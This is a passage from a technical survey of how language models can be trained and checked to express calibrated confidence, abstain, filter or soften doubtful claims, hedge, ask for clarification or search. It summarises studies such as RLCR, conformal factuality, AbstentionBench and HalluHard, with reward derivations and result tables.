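A correct answer earns 1 − (1 − q)² = 2q − q², and a wrong one earns −q². If the answer has probability p of being correct, the expected reward is

p(2q − q²) − (1 − p)q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)²

The second term is never positive, so the model maximizes its expected reward, at p², by stating q = p. If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, the expected reward is 0.36 when the model states 60%, but only 0.20 when it states 100%. Finding an answer with an 80% chance of being right raises the maximum to 0.64, so the model still has an incentive to be accurate.

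The y at the start of the formula keeps the model from scoring better by giving a deliberately absurd answer with a stated confidence of 0%, which earns zero. Without the y, stating q = p would earn −p(1 − p), or −0.24 for the 60% answer, which is worse than zero. With the y, the 60% answer earns 0.36.

Damani and colleagues point out that the logarithmic score, another standard measure of forecasts, doesn't work here even with the y included. It would give the 60% answer 0.6 + 0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.4 ln 0.4 = −0.07, so the absurd answer would again score higher.

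The squared reward can also be derived from thresholds. Suppose a program releases an answer whenever q is above t, and scores 1 − t if the answer is right and −t if it is wrong (the usual rewards divided by 1 + L). Averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1, a right answer earns q − q²/2 and a wrong one −q²/2, which is half the RLCR reward. Training with the RLCR reward therefore prepares the model for every threshold at once. Wu and colleagues derived the same reward in a similar way after their attempt to put thresholds in the prompt failed.

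One weakness is that p² is almost flat near zero, so a model that is nearly always wrong gains little from a small improvement. Che and colleagues therefore give correctness more weight than calibration by doubling the y in the reward. This raises the best expected reward to p + p², so small improvements earn noticeably more even when p is near zero.

### How well the trained models do

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on a modified version of HotpotQA, a set of questions about short passages. They had removed some of the passages needed to answer the questions. The table compares RLCR with ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards only correct answers. The "separate classifier" is a second model of the same size, trained to judge the first model's answers. All the systems answer every question, so coverage is 100% until a program applies a threshold.

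| Questions and model | Accuracy | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA: before training | 40% | 0.54 | 53% |
| HotpotQA: ordinary reinforcement learning | 63% | 0.50 | 37% |
| HotpotQA: the same, with a separate classifier | 63% | 0.66 | 7% |
| HotpotQA: RLCR | 62% | 0.69 | 3% |
| Six other sets: before training | 53% | 0.54 | 40% |
| Six other sets: ordinary reinforcement learning | 54% | 0.50 | 46% |
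| Six other sets: the same, with a separate classifier | 54% | 0.58 | 24% |
| Six other sets: RLCR | 56% | 0.68 | 21% |

RLCR greatly improved calibration with almost no loss of accuracy. On HotpotQA itself, the average probability of the answer's tokens after ordinary training ranked answers slightly better than RLCR did, with an AUROC of 0.72. A developer who recalibrated that score might do as well without RLCR, but the score's AUROC was only 0.60 on the other six datasets. RLCR's calibration error on those six was 21%, which is still too large for a program to use the stated percentages directly.

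Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct with the same reward, using only maths problems. They tested it on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard maths problems, and on the factual questions in SimpleQA.

| Questions and model | Accuracy | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeyondAIME: Qwen3-4B before training | 29% | 0.72 | 63% |
| BeyondAIME: Qwen3-4B after training | 40% | 0.90 | 18% |
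| BeyondAIME: GPT-5 | 68% | 0.71 | 16% |
| SimpleQA: Qwen3-4B before training | 6% | 0.56 | 82% |
| SimpleQA: Qwen3-4B after training | 6% | 0.70 | 46% |
| SimpleQA: GPT-5 | 44% | 0.84 | 10% |

On the maths problems, the small model was better than GPT-5 at ranking its own answers. Wu and colleagues emphasize how much abstaining improves the ratio of right to wrong answers, averaged over all thresholds. The ratio rose from about 0.65 to 1.5 for the small model and from 2.1 to 2.6 for GPT-5, which improved less but still gave more right answers for each wrong one.

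Wu and colleagues call calibration a skill that transfers to new subjects. The AUROC on SimpleQA supports this, but the model's confidence percentages are of little use there. With a threshold of 50%, the trained model made the right decision (answering correctly or withholding a wrong answer) on 54% of the questions. Only about 6% of its answers were correct, including those it withheld, so it must have answered 40 to 52% of the questions and got at least 88% of those wrong. Withholding every answer would have been the right decision on about 94% of the questions.

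He and colleagues compared their method with RLCR on eight benchmarks. In the next table, the shortfall is how far the accuracy of the answers given fell below the requested threshold t, averaged over ten thresholds from 0 to 90%. The score, given per 100 questions, adds 1 − t for each right answer, subtracts t for each wrong one and counts abstentions as zero, so it reflects coverage as well as errors.

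| Model and training | Accuracy if it must answer | Shortfall (points) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, ordinary | 58.2% | 4.9 | 16.7 |
| Qwen3-4B, RLCR | 57.4% | 9.0 | 23.5 |
| Qwen3-4B, threshold in prompt | 57.4% | 1.3 | 21.4 |
| Qwen3-30B, ordinary | 64.0% | 4.5 | 19.5 |
| Qwen3-30B, RLCR | 64.2% | 2.5 | 23.6 |
| Qwen3-30B, threshold in prompt | 64.1% | 0.1 | 26.1 |

Neither method is clearly better. RLCR scored higher on the small model and lower on the large one, where the two methods had similar error rates at equal coverage. The practical difference is that RLCR's percentages came only in steps of ten points, while He and colleagues' model could respond to smaller changes in the threshold.

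The pooled figures also don't show how badly the large model did on SimpleQA-Verified, a cleaned-up version of SimpleQA. It scored −13 with the threshold in the prompt and −31 with RLCR, and its accuracy fell about 37 points short of the requested threshold with either method. A developer can't assume that a model trained to abstain on maths and reading will abstain properly when it has to recall obscure facts.

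### Training the model or checking its answers

An alternative is to leave the model unchanged and train a separate selector to decide which answers to release. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues compared the two approaches on Qwen3-14B in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (October 2026). They ran four versions of reinforcement learning three times each. For the alternative, they trained a selector on 8,000 of the original model's answers to judge whether each was right, then recalibrated it on 500 other questions.

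All the training and calibration questions came from TriviaQA, and NQ-Open was used to test the model on a new source. The table gives averages over thresholds of 65% and 85%, which weren't used in the reinforcement learning. Scores are per 100 questions and use the same scoring rule as the previous table.

| Questions and method | Answered | Wrong, of answers given | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA: threshold in prompt, no training | 79.4% | 42.9% | −14.12 |
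| TriviaQA: best reinforcement learning version | 27.6% | 22.1% | +0.91 |
| TriviaQA: recalibrated "True" or "False" self-check | 20.2% | 23.0% | +2.42 |
| TriviaQA: trained selector | 30.9% | 14.5% | +4.25 |
| NQ-Open: threshold in prompt, no training | 57.1% | 74.1% | −27.86 |
| NQ-Open: best reinforcement learning version | 10.0% | 48.5% | −2.25 |
| NQ-Open: recalibrated "True" or "False" self-check | 10.7% | 63.6% | −3.08 |
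| NQ-Open: trained selector | 9.5% | 43.0% | −1.20 |

On TriviaQA, the selector answered more questions than the self-check with fewer errors, and it scored higher in all three runs. It also ranked answers better, with an AUROC of 0.85 versus 0.78, and its Brier score was lower, at 0.154 versus 0.189. On NQ-Open its AUROC was 0.79, but it scored lower than it would have by never answering, because its calibration didn't carry over to the new questions.

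Reinforcement learning did much better than the prompt alone, but the differences between its four versions changed from run to run, and Terven and colleagues regard those results as inconclusive. They used only 504 questions for this training, compared with 2,000 for the selector. Their rewards were 1 − t for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −t for a wrong answer, which is what the formula from He and colleagues gives at b = 1. When every reply in a group is an answer, the gap between right and wrong is then 1 at any threshold, so the model learns nothing about the threshold from that group. The model trained by He and colleagues also failed to respond to the threshold when they kept b at 1 throughout. A better reward schedule might therefore have helped.

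The selector also took less time to train, at 1.9 hours for three runs compared with 23.7 hours for the twelve reinforcement learning runs. However, it adds a scoring step for every answer after deployment. For a developer with a few thousand labelled questions, it is the more sensible option to try first.

### Does reasoning training make abstention worse?

Most reasoning models are trained with rewards for correct final answers and get no credit for recognizing that a question can't be answered. *AbstentionBench*, which Meta researchers published in 2025, tests the effect of this training. Its 20 datasets contain more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, along with answerable ones. The unanswerable questions may concern things nobody knows or events after the model's training, rest on a false premise, depend on personal opinion, be unclear about what the user wants, or leave out necessary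 information. For example, one asks how much prednisone to give a dog that was prescribed 5 mg per kilogram, without giving the dog's weight. The researchers also made new unanswerable questions by keeping only the final sentence of maths and science problems.

The main measure is the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstains. To isolate the effect of reasoning training, the researchers compared two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 Distill and s1.1, with the ordinary models they were made from (Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 32B respectively). The reasoning models abstained 24% less on average, and they abstained less even on maths and science, where the training had made them more accurate. Letting the models reason for longer generally raised accuracy further but left abstention unchanged or worse. The models often expressed doubt in their written reasoning and then left it out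 of the final answer.

The reward seems more likely than the reasoning itself to make models worse at abstaining. The Meta researchers also tested Tülu 3, a model whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. Abstention improved in most categories during the earlier stages and got worse after reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. Damani and colleagues' results also suggest that the reward is the cause. On unfamiliar tasks, rewarding only correct answers increased calibration error from 40% to 46%, while RLCR, which also trained the model to reason, reduced it to 21%.

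The 24% figure comes from two open models from early 2025 and may not apply to the reasoning models of 2026. GPT-5-thinking-mini abstained on about half of the SimpleQA questions, but all SimpleQA questions have answers, so that result doesn't show whether a model detects unanswerable ones.

Some newer open models still favour answering when they should abstain. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested ten models of 3 to 14 billion parameters, including Qwen 3.5. On average, the models favoured answering on 27% of the unanswerable questions, with individual models ranging from 11% to 41%. The study didn't compare reasoning models with versions of the same models without reasoning training, so it doesn't show whether that training still reduces abstention.

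### What happens inside the network

In 2025, Anthropic researchers traced the activations of one of the company's Claude models and proposed a mechanism for abstention. They found a "can't answer" circuit that is active by default, so the model abstains when asked about an unfamiliar name. If the name is familiar, other parts of the network switch the circuit off and the model answers. This would explain some hallucinations, because a name that appeared often in training can switch the circuit off even if the model never learned the fact in question.

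Nguyen and colleagues looked for the components that decide between answering and abstaining. They measured the model's preference just before it writes the first token:

margin = highest score of any token that could begin an answer − highest score of any token that could begin an abstention

A positive margin means the model favours answering, and the margin's sign matched what the model did 97.6% of the time. The margin was usually lower for unanswerable questions, with an average AUROC of 0.81, so the network carries information about which questions are unanswerable, but often not enough to bring the margin below zero.

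In a typical model, about 5% of the components strongly influenced the margin. Those that push towards answering mostly act in earlier layers, and those that push towards abstaining act later, often too weakly to reverse the preference for answering. Amplifying the output of the abstaining components up to threefold cut mistaken answers to unanswerable questions from about 30% to 20%. But mistaken abstentions rose from 32% to 42%, so this mainly made the models abstain more often overall. Even amplifying the output a thousandfold didn't eliminate the mistaken answers.

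This order of events doesn't fully match Anthropic's account, in which the model abstains by default and answers only when something overrides that default. The studies used different models and different kinds of question, and both mechanisms could exist.

A small classifier that reads the components Nguyen and colleagues identified was better than the models themselves at deciding when to abstain. It was right on 81% of questions, compared with 69% for the sign of the margin, and it reduced mistaken abstentions from 32% to 13%. An existing method that reads the network's activations more broadly averaged 79%, so most of the gain doesn't depend on having found the right components. The study leaves out wrong answers to answerable questions, so the classifier might not detect errors such as an invented birthday.

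## Giving part of an answer or saying how sure it is

Long answers usually mix reliable facts with guesses. If a biography makes ten claims, each with an independent 90% chance of being true, the chance that it contains no errors is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. A system that refused to write anything likely to contain an error would refuse to write all such biographies, although about nine in ten of their claims would be true. It could keep much of the useful content by dropping only the doubtful claims, making them vaguer, or stating how doubtful they are.

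### Filtering a long answer claim by claim

Filtering takes four steps:

1. The model writes its answer as usual.
2. A model splits the text into short claims that make sense on their own. "She was a Scottish botanist born in Perth" becomes three claims.
3. The program gives each claim a confidence score, for example by asking for a percentage or by counting how many other sampled answers support the claim.
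4. The program drops every claim that scores below a threshold, and a model turns the rest back into continuous text.

The table shows an invented biography of a botanist.

| Claim | True? | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| She was a botanist | yes | 98% |
| She was Scottish | yes | 95% |
| She studied mosses | yes | 91% |
| She taught in Glasgow | no | 88% |
| She wrote a field guide | yes | 82% |
| She was born in Perth | yes | 74% |
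| She died in 1950 | yes | 66% |
| She was born on 3 May 1884 | no | 55% |
| She won a medal in 1921 | no | 48% |
| She married a geologist | yes | 45% |

The decision rule applies to individual claims as well as whole answers. An error penalty L of 1.5 gives a threshold of 60%, and an L of 9 gives 90%.

| Threshold | Claims kept | True claims lost | False claims removed | Score at L = 1.5 | Score at L = 9 |
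|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0 | 0 | 2.5 | −20 |
| 60% | 7 | 1 | 2 | 4.5 | −3 |
| 90% | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Raising the threshold from 60% to 90% removes one more false claim and three more true ones, so it pays only if L is above 3. (This counts every claim as equally valuable, though few readers need to hear that a botanist was a botanist.)

The last step can introduce new errors. If the original text said that the medal led to a professorship, a sentence about the professorship may not make sense without the medal, and the model may invent a link to fill the gap.

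### Conformal factuality

Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, choose the threshold so that, with probability at least 1 − α, every claim left in the answer is true. For each calibration text, their program finds the highest score of any false claim. In the botanist's biography this score is 88%, so any higher threshold would remove all the errors. The program then uses the usual conformal rule to pick one of these scores and sets the threshold just above it.

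They tested this with GPT-4 on 50 biographies, 50 questions that people had typed into Google and 50 maths problems, and checked the claims by hand. The most promising score came from sampling five more answers and having GPT-4 judge whether each one supported the claim (+1), contradicted it (−1) or was unrelated to it (0).

On the biographies, filtering raised the share of texts without a false claim from about 25% to about 80%, but removed about half of the claims. On the Google questions, it raised the share by about 15 percentage points and removed a quarter of the claims. On the maths problems, it achieved a similar gain by removing only about a tenth of the claims.

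An answer can still be useful after filtering removes some of its claims. In a biography of Michael Valpy, a Canadian journalist, filtering removed his birth date and a claim about award nominations but kept the account of his newspaper career. In a maths problem, GPT-4 was asked to add three powers of the imaginary number i and got one of them wrong. Filtering removed that step and the wrong total, leaving the reader one power to work out.

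The guarantee again holds only on average. When Mohri and Hashimoto repeatedly split their 50 texts in half, the share of fully correct texts varied with a standard deviation of about nine percentage points. The guarantee also assumes that the final rewriting neither adds nor removes a claim. Mohri and Hashimoto suggest showing readers the list of claims next to the text so they can check this.

### Answers that are true but empty

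An answer with no claims contains no false ones, so conformal factuality counts it as correct. In one of Mohri and Hashimoto's examples, about a Colombian high jumper, the program removed every claim and recommended a search engine instead.

In *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers*, Rehman and Yeh (2026) measured how often this happens. They let OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and the older Llama 3.1 8B search Wikipedia up to three times before answering, then filtered the claims. The table gives their results for a 95% target on three question sets. An answer is "fully supported" if the checking model found support for every claim. The last column is calculated from the published averages, assuming that an empty answer counts as an abstention with no penalty and that an answer with any claims left is worth as much as the full one.

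| Model and questions | Fully supported before filtering | Answers not empty after filtering | Fully supported, of those | Pays if L is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna, HotpotQA | 81% | 36% | 95% | 2.8 |
| GPT-6 Luna, Natural Questions | 65% | 17% | 89% | 1.5 |
| GPT-6 Luna, TriviaQA | 85% | 51% | 96% | 2.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, HotpotQA | 71% | 39% | 93% | 1.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Natural Questions | 65% | 21% | 91% | 1.4 |
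| Llama 3.1 8B, TriviaQA | 67% | 60% | 95% | 0.3 |

With the filter, GPT-6 Luna scores about 98% on Natural Questions if empty answers count as correct. But only about 15 users in 100 would get a supported, non-empty answer, compared with 65 without the filter.

A target of 80% works much better there. It cuts the number of answers with an unsupported claim from 35 to 17 per 100, while the number of fully supported answers falls only from 65 to 62. Raising the target from 80% to 95% avoids about 16 more answers with an unsupported claim but loses about 47 fully supported ones, so it is worthwhile only if L is above 3.

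Part of the loss comes from the small calibration sets. With 30 questions and a 95% target, the conformal rule picks the highest of the 30 values, so a single high-scoring false claim sets the threshold for every later answer. The score is also crude. It multiplies the similarity between the search query and a passage by the similarity between the passage and the claim, so a claim with the wrong birth year can score high because it closely resembles the passage that gives the right one. Since each model family checked its own claims, some of the "supported" ones may also be false.

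In *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), an earlier study by the same pair, only 78% and 72% of non-empty answers were fully supported in two cases, although the overall figures were much better.

The text left after filtering may not answer the question. If someone asks when the botanist died, "She was a botanist" is true but doesn't help. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, therefore also measure whether the remaining text contains enough correct information to work out the answer. They include only questions for which the unfiltered text contained enough, so that they don't count the model's own gaps against the filter. At high targets, few true claims survived under any of the scores they tried.

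Using a larger language model to score the claims didn't reliably help. A small entailment model that compared each claim with a reference text did as well or better. By the researchers' estimates, it needs about a thirtieth as much computation as gpt-oss-20b, a mid-sized open model, for the same amount of text. A developer who has trustworthy reference texts should probably try the entailment model first.

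### Making a claim less specific

Making a doubtful claim less specific often makes it much more likely to be true. In *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026) have the model write less and less specific versions of each doubtful claim and give each version a confidence percentage. The program keeps the most specific version whose confidence clears the threshold, and drops the claim only if none does.

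For the botanist, the series might run from "born on 3 May 1884" (55%) through "born in 1884" (61%) to "born in the 1880s" (93%). "Taught in Glasgow" (88%) might become "taught at a Scottish university" (94%). If she was born in 1886 and taught in Aberdeen, the vaguest version of each claim is still true. At a threshold of 90%, the biography has at least five true claims instead of three.

To measure how much a vaguer claim still tells the reader, Goren and colleagues count how many people it could describe:

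information = 1 − log(people who fit the claim)/log(all people)

Wikidata, a public database, lists about 12.35 million people, of whom 20,313 were born in London and 135,340 in England. "Born in London" therefore has an information score of 0.39, and "born in England" has a score of 0.28. Replacing "London" with "England" keeps about 70% of the information that deleting the claim would lose.

They compared softening with deletion on five models, plotting the share of wrong claims against the information kept. Softening reduced the area under this curve by an average of 21% for biographies and 13% for questions on other topics. For GPT-5.2, the reductions were 36% and 11%. Simply asking a model to revise its own answer and soften uncertain claims was less effective. For the same amount of information kept, the share of wrong claims was about 11 percentage points higher on biographies and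 4 points higher on the other topics.

Human and language-model judges generally preferred the softened texts to the originals, though the strength of this preference depended on the model. The method can't soften a false claim that the model is sure of, and it takes about as much extra time as asking the model to reason for longer.

Jiang, Liu and Van Durme (2025), in *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*, take the alternatives from 100 sampled answers instead. They group the answers by meaning, start with the largest group and add the groups closest to it. Asked when Brexit happened, a model might mostly answer 2020 but sometimes 2019 or 2016. The method adds 2019 before 2016, even if 2016 is more common, because a short phrase can cover neighbouring years. A language model then writes a claim that covers the chosen groups, and they use a calibration set to decide how many of the 100 answers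 the claim has to cover.

Softened claims can also contain little information. Jiang and colleagues trained a model to rewrite claims at a requested level of confidence. At a medium level, it changed Miguel Díaz's birth date from 8 May 1994 to the year 1994. At a higher level, it wrote that he was born "on a day that is not a typical or common birthdate". Their accuracy measure doesn't penalize vagueness, so a developer who uses it also needs to measure how informative the claims are, for example with the measure from Goren and colleagues.

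### Hedges that readers can use

A hedged answer keeps the detail and lets the reader decide whether to use it. The reader may know better than the developer how much harm a mistake would do. If a model is 60% sure of an answer, a reader with an error penalty of 1 should use it and a reader with a penalty of 3 should not, but a system with one fixed threshold has to give both the same response. Hedging works only if readers can tell from the wording that the answer has about a 60% chance of being right.

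*Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) calls a model linguistically calibrated if people who read its text make well-calibrated forecasts when answering related questions. For example, "I'm fairly sure" works well if readers take it to mean a 70% chance and about 70% of such claims are true. A model can therefore be calibrated for one group of readers but not for another.

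"Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations" trained Llama 2 7B in two stages. In the first, the model wrote many paragraphs on the same topic, and a second model merged them into one, stating a confidence for each claim based on how many of the paragraphs made it. Llama then learned to imitate the merged paragraphs. The second stage used reinforcement learning. A simulated reader was given a paragraph written by Llama and assigned probabilities to the possible answers to a related question. The reward was the logarithm of the probability it gave to the right answer.

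Suppose the evidence supports diagnosis A with 60% probability and B and C with 20% each. A text that says so leads the reader to the same figures, and the average reward is 0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.4 ln 0.2 = −0.95. A text that simply asserts A might lead the reader to give A 98% and the others 1% each. The average is then 0.6 ln 0.98 + 0.4 ln 0.01 = −1.85, so the honest text earns more. (The logarithmic score is safe here, although it was not in the reward that Damani and colleagues considered. An absurd answer would leave the right one with almost no probability and earn a terrible score.)

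Readers of the trained model's texts made much better calibrated forecasts than readers of texts from a version trained only to be correct, and their forecasts were at least comparable in accuracy. This held for human readers on trivia, and also for simulated readers on science questions. Readers were told to ignore what they already knew, so the experiment measures what the text conveys, not how people weigh it against their own opinions.

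Band and colleagues also warn that if a model attached its average accuracy to every claim, its stated confidence would be calibrated but useless, like score B in the table of ten questions. The next table shows how the same problem affects readers, using an invented system that gives 1,000 answers, 100 of them wrong.

| Answers with a hedge | Errors among them | Errors found per 100 checks |
|---|---|---|
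| All 1,000 | 100 | 10 |
| 200 chosen at random | 20 | 10 |
| 200 chosen with a useful confidence score | 70 | 35 |

In the first two rows, a reader who checks the hedged answers finds no more errors per check than one who checks answers at random. A standing notice that the system can make mistakes belongs in the first row.

### How readers respond

A model's ordinary explanations don't show readers how uncertain it is. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), people read models' answers and estimated how likely each was to be right. Their estimates had a much higher calibration error than the models' internal confidence. On multiple-choice questions, this was mainly because people overestimated the models' accuracy.

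The choice of words makes an enormous difference. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) lists how often people relied on an answer after various openings.

| Opening | People who relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I would answer it's" | 68% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

The percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests only about 25 responses per phrase. The gap between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" may therefore be chance, but the gap between the first row and the rest is not. "I'm not sure" was also the most common hedge in the chat models' output, and readers treated it almost as a refusal. A model that uses it at 60% confidence therefore loses most of the benefit of giving a hedged answer instead of refusing.

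Hedges can help people avoid errors. In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Most participants saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, and they could also look things up elsewhere. The engine was right on four of the eight questions and hedged on four. Participants who saw first-person hedges ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") agreed with the engine less often and got more answers right than those who saw no hedges. Kim and colleagues attribute the gain to participants accepting fewer wrong answers, though participants still accepted some. Impersonal hedges ("There is uncertainty, but it seems...") had weaker effects that were not statistically significant.

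The benefit may depend on how inaccurate the engine was. The hedges were unrelated to whether an answer was right, but an engine that gets half of yes-or-no questions right is no better than guessing, so almost any reason to look elsewhere would have helped. If people who look elsewhere find the right answer 60% of the time, abandoning a hedged answer raises their chance of being right by 10 percentage points. With an engine that is right 90% of the time, abandoning a randomly hedged answer would lower that chance by 30 points.

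More detailed displays of uncertainty don't necessarily make people more careful. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) ran a similar experiment with 192 people and eight medical answers from GPT-4o-mini, half of them wrong. One group saw the answers alone. The others also saw a single uncertainty bar for the whole answer, a diagram with a percentage for each supporting or opposing argument, or red shading on the words with low token probabilities.

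The shading made people agree with the model more often. The bar and the diagram barely changed how often people agreed with it, but made them less confident in their own answers. With the diagram, people also did fewer web searches and opened fewer of the links provided. None of the displays reliably improved accuracy. Villavicencio and colleagues think this may be because the questions were so hard.

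The displays also used different scores, with stated percentages for the bar and the diagram and token probabilities for the shading. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of showing more detail from the effect of the score. The researchers deliberately didn't select answers with good scores, because current models are often overconfident when they are wrong. People who rely on such percentages instead of opening a link lose a chance to catch the error.

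## Asking, searching, handing over or stopping

A system can often reduce uncertainty by asking what the user meant, looking something up, or passing the question on, whereas a vague or hedged answer does not reduce it. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues argue that developers mostly just reject doubtful answers because they lack tools to distinguish the sources of uncertainty. The table matches each source with an action.

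| Source of the doubt | How to recognize it | Action | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| The request has several meanings | Answers agree once the request names one meaning | Ask the user | The user leaves instead of replying |
| The model lacks a published fact | Answers vary although the request is clear | Search | The search finds irrelevant or misleading text |
| The question is hard | Answers vary even with the right text at hand | Stronger model or a person | The question is hard for them too |
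| Nobody knows the answer | Neither a clarification nor a search settles it | Say so | The search finds something that looks like an answer |
| The next action can't be undone | The tool pays, sends or deletes something | Stop and get approval | Users tire of approving things |

An error that the model repeats in every sample shows none of the signs in the first three rows.

### Choosing among several options

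The rule for two options compares answering with refusing. With more options, the system estimates what each is worth and picks the best. If an action produces a right answer with probability c and a wrong one with probability w, and costs k, it is worth

c − w × L − (1 − c − w) × a − k

where L is the penalty for an error and a the penalty for leaving the user without an answer.

Suppose a reviewer checks the model's answer and releases it only if it is right, and each check subtracts a fixed amount k from the value of the outcome. If a is zero, checking is worth p − k, answering directly is worth p − (1 − p)L, and refusing is worth nothing. Checking beats refusing when p is above k, and beats answering directly when p is below 1 − k/L. With L = 3 and k = 0.3, checking is the best option when p is between 30% and 90%.

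| Chance the answer is right | Answer | Have it checked | Refuse | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −2.2 | −0.1 | 0 | Refuse |
| 50% | −1.0 | 0.2 | 0 | Check |
| 80% | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0 | Check |
| 95% | 0.8 | 0.65 | 0 | Answer |

Below 30% confidence, the reviewer would mostly be paid to confirm that the answer is wrong. The band shrinks as the price rises and disappears at k = 0.75, the same value as the threshold for the two-option rule. It also shrinks if the reviewer makes mistakes. A reviewer who misses one wrong answer in ten is worth paying only between 46% and 89%.

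The system can also hand the question to a person who writes a new answer. If this takes 0.6 off the value of a right answer and the person is always right, handing over is worth 0.4, however unsure the model is. The system should then hand over when the model's confidence is below 70%, request a check from 70% to 90%, and answer above 90%, without ever refusing.

Whether to hand questions to a stronger model depends on its accuracy on the questions it receives, which will be harder than average. Suppose it gets 97% of the easy four-fifths of questions right and 62% of the rest, or 90% overall. If it receives only the hard ones, its average score at L = 3 is 0.62 − 0.38 × 3 = −0.52 per question, so refusing them would be better.

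### Asking the user

The reply to a good clarifying question should narrow down the answer. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues describe a method by Kobalczyk and colleagues that picks the question with the highest expected information gain, meaning the largest average reduction in entropy. Suppose "When did the war end?" could refer to four twentieth-century wars, all equally likely. The entropy is then two bits. Asking "Which war?" removes both bits, "Was it a world war?" removes one if two of the four were world wars, and "Was it in the twentieth century?" removes none.

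A program can estimate whether a clarifying question would help before asking the user. The model writes several replies the user might give and answers the original question under each. If the entropy of its answers falls, the request was ambiguous. If the entropy stays high under every reply, the model lacks knowledge and should search instead. In work by Hou and colleagues that the same paper discusses, this fall in entropy detected ambiguous questions better than total entropy did. A request can also be impossible. For robots, Park and colleagues have the model check for this first, so that it asks only about requests the robot could carry out.

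Information gain doesn't measure how bad a mistake is. If a wrong answer loses 3 points (L = 3), a model split evenly between two meanings loses 1 point on average by answering. If asking which meaning the user intended loses 0.1 points, the model knows the answer for both meanings, and one user in five leaves rather than reply, asking gains 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 points on average. The model should then answer without asking only when it is more than 92.5% sure what the user meant.

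### How much searching helps

For short factual questions, search removes most errors. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) cites a score of 95.1% on SimpleQA for GPT-5-thinking with web search. GPT-5 without search scored 49% in the test by Kalai and colleagues. About 3% of SimpleQA's reference answers are thought to be wrong, so scores can't rise much further.

Their own benchmark is much harder. It has 950 opening questions on law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming, and a second model plays a user who asks follow-ups. The tested model has to cite a source for each factual claim. Except in programming, a judge program then reads the cited source in full. A claim counts as hallucinated if the source doesn't exist or doesn't support it. Web search cut the share of hallucinated claims from 60.0% to 30.2% for Claude Opus 4.5 and from 53.8% to 38.2% for GPT-5.2-thinking,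 though it didn't help in every domain.

The errors that remain after a search are often hard to spot, because the model cites a real and relevant document for something the document doesn't support. Some of the 30% counted as hallucinated may be less serious than they sound, because the count includes true claims with the wrong citation. The judge's decisions about content also differed from those of human annotators in about 12% of cases.

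### Searching for answers that don't exist

Search can also lead a model to answer when it should abstain. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable. With search, average accuracy on the answerable half rose from 55.5% to 68.8%, but the abstention rate on the unanswerable half fell from 54.7% to 47.7%. Models did worst on questions that left out a necessary detail, such as "What is the capital of Georgia?", which could mean the country or the US state. With search, they abstained on only 22% of these.

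Much of the average fall comes from one small model, Hermes3-3B, whose abstention rate dropped from 61% to 28%. Without it, the average calculated from the published figures falls from about 53% to 50%, so for most of these models the harm is modest, while accuracy improves substantially.

The likely reason for the harm is that people write down what is known far more often than what isn't. A search for the winner of the 2030 World Cup, for example, will find many pages about football but few saying that nobody has won it yet. Six models abstained 89 to 99% of the time when all the evidence retrieved for an unanswerable question suggested that it had no answer, but 16 to 20% of the time when all of it seemed to support some answer. Only 13 to 22% of the documents that the searches returned suggested that the question had no answer.

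Adding examples of proper abstention to the prompt raised the six models' abstention rate from 50.2% to 63.4% and lowered accuracy on answerable questions from 71.4% to 69.6%. If answerable and unanswerable questions are equally common and the lost answers became refusals, the examples are worthwhile at any L above 0.14. If only one question in twenty is unanswerable, L has to exceed 2.6. A developer therefore needs a rough idea of how often users ask unanswerable questions.

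Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, found a similar drop in abstention in older models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 84% of questions without retrieved text and on 52% with it, while Gemini 1.5 Pro's rate fell from 100% to 19%. Some of this drop is expected, because the retrieved text often contains the answer. To separate those cases from the rest, they call a text sufficient if a reader could work out a plausible answer from it. "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient for naming Ali's country, because there is also a Paris in Texas, but adding that Ali took the train from Paris to Marseille makes it sufficient. Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly judged whether the text was sufficient in 93% of 115 hand-labelled examples.

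Refusing whenever the text is insufficient would withhold many correct answers, because models still got 35 to 62% of such questions right. Joren and colleagues combined the sufficiency label with the model's confidence in a logistic regression, and had the model abstain when the resulting score was low. This raised accuracy on the questions it answered by up to 10 percentage points compared with using confidence alone, though the label brought no improvement for one combination of model and dataset.

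### False confidence and needless refusals

A search can raise a model's confidence without making its answer correct. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compares three versions of Qwen2.5-3B: one without tools, one prompted to use a tool and one trained to use it. The table gives the average confidence each version stated on questions that all three got wrong, so lower is better.

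| Questions and tool | No tool | Prompted | Trained |
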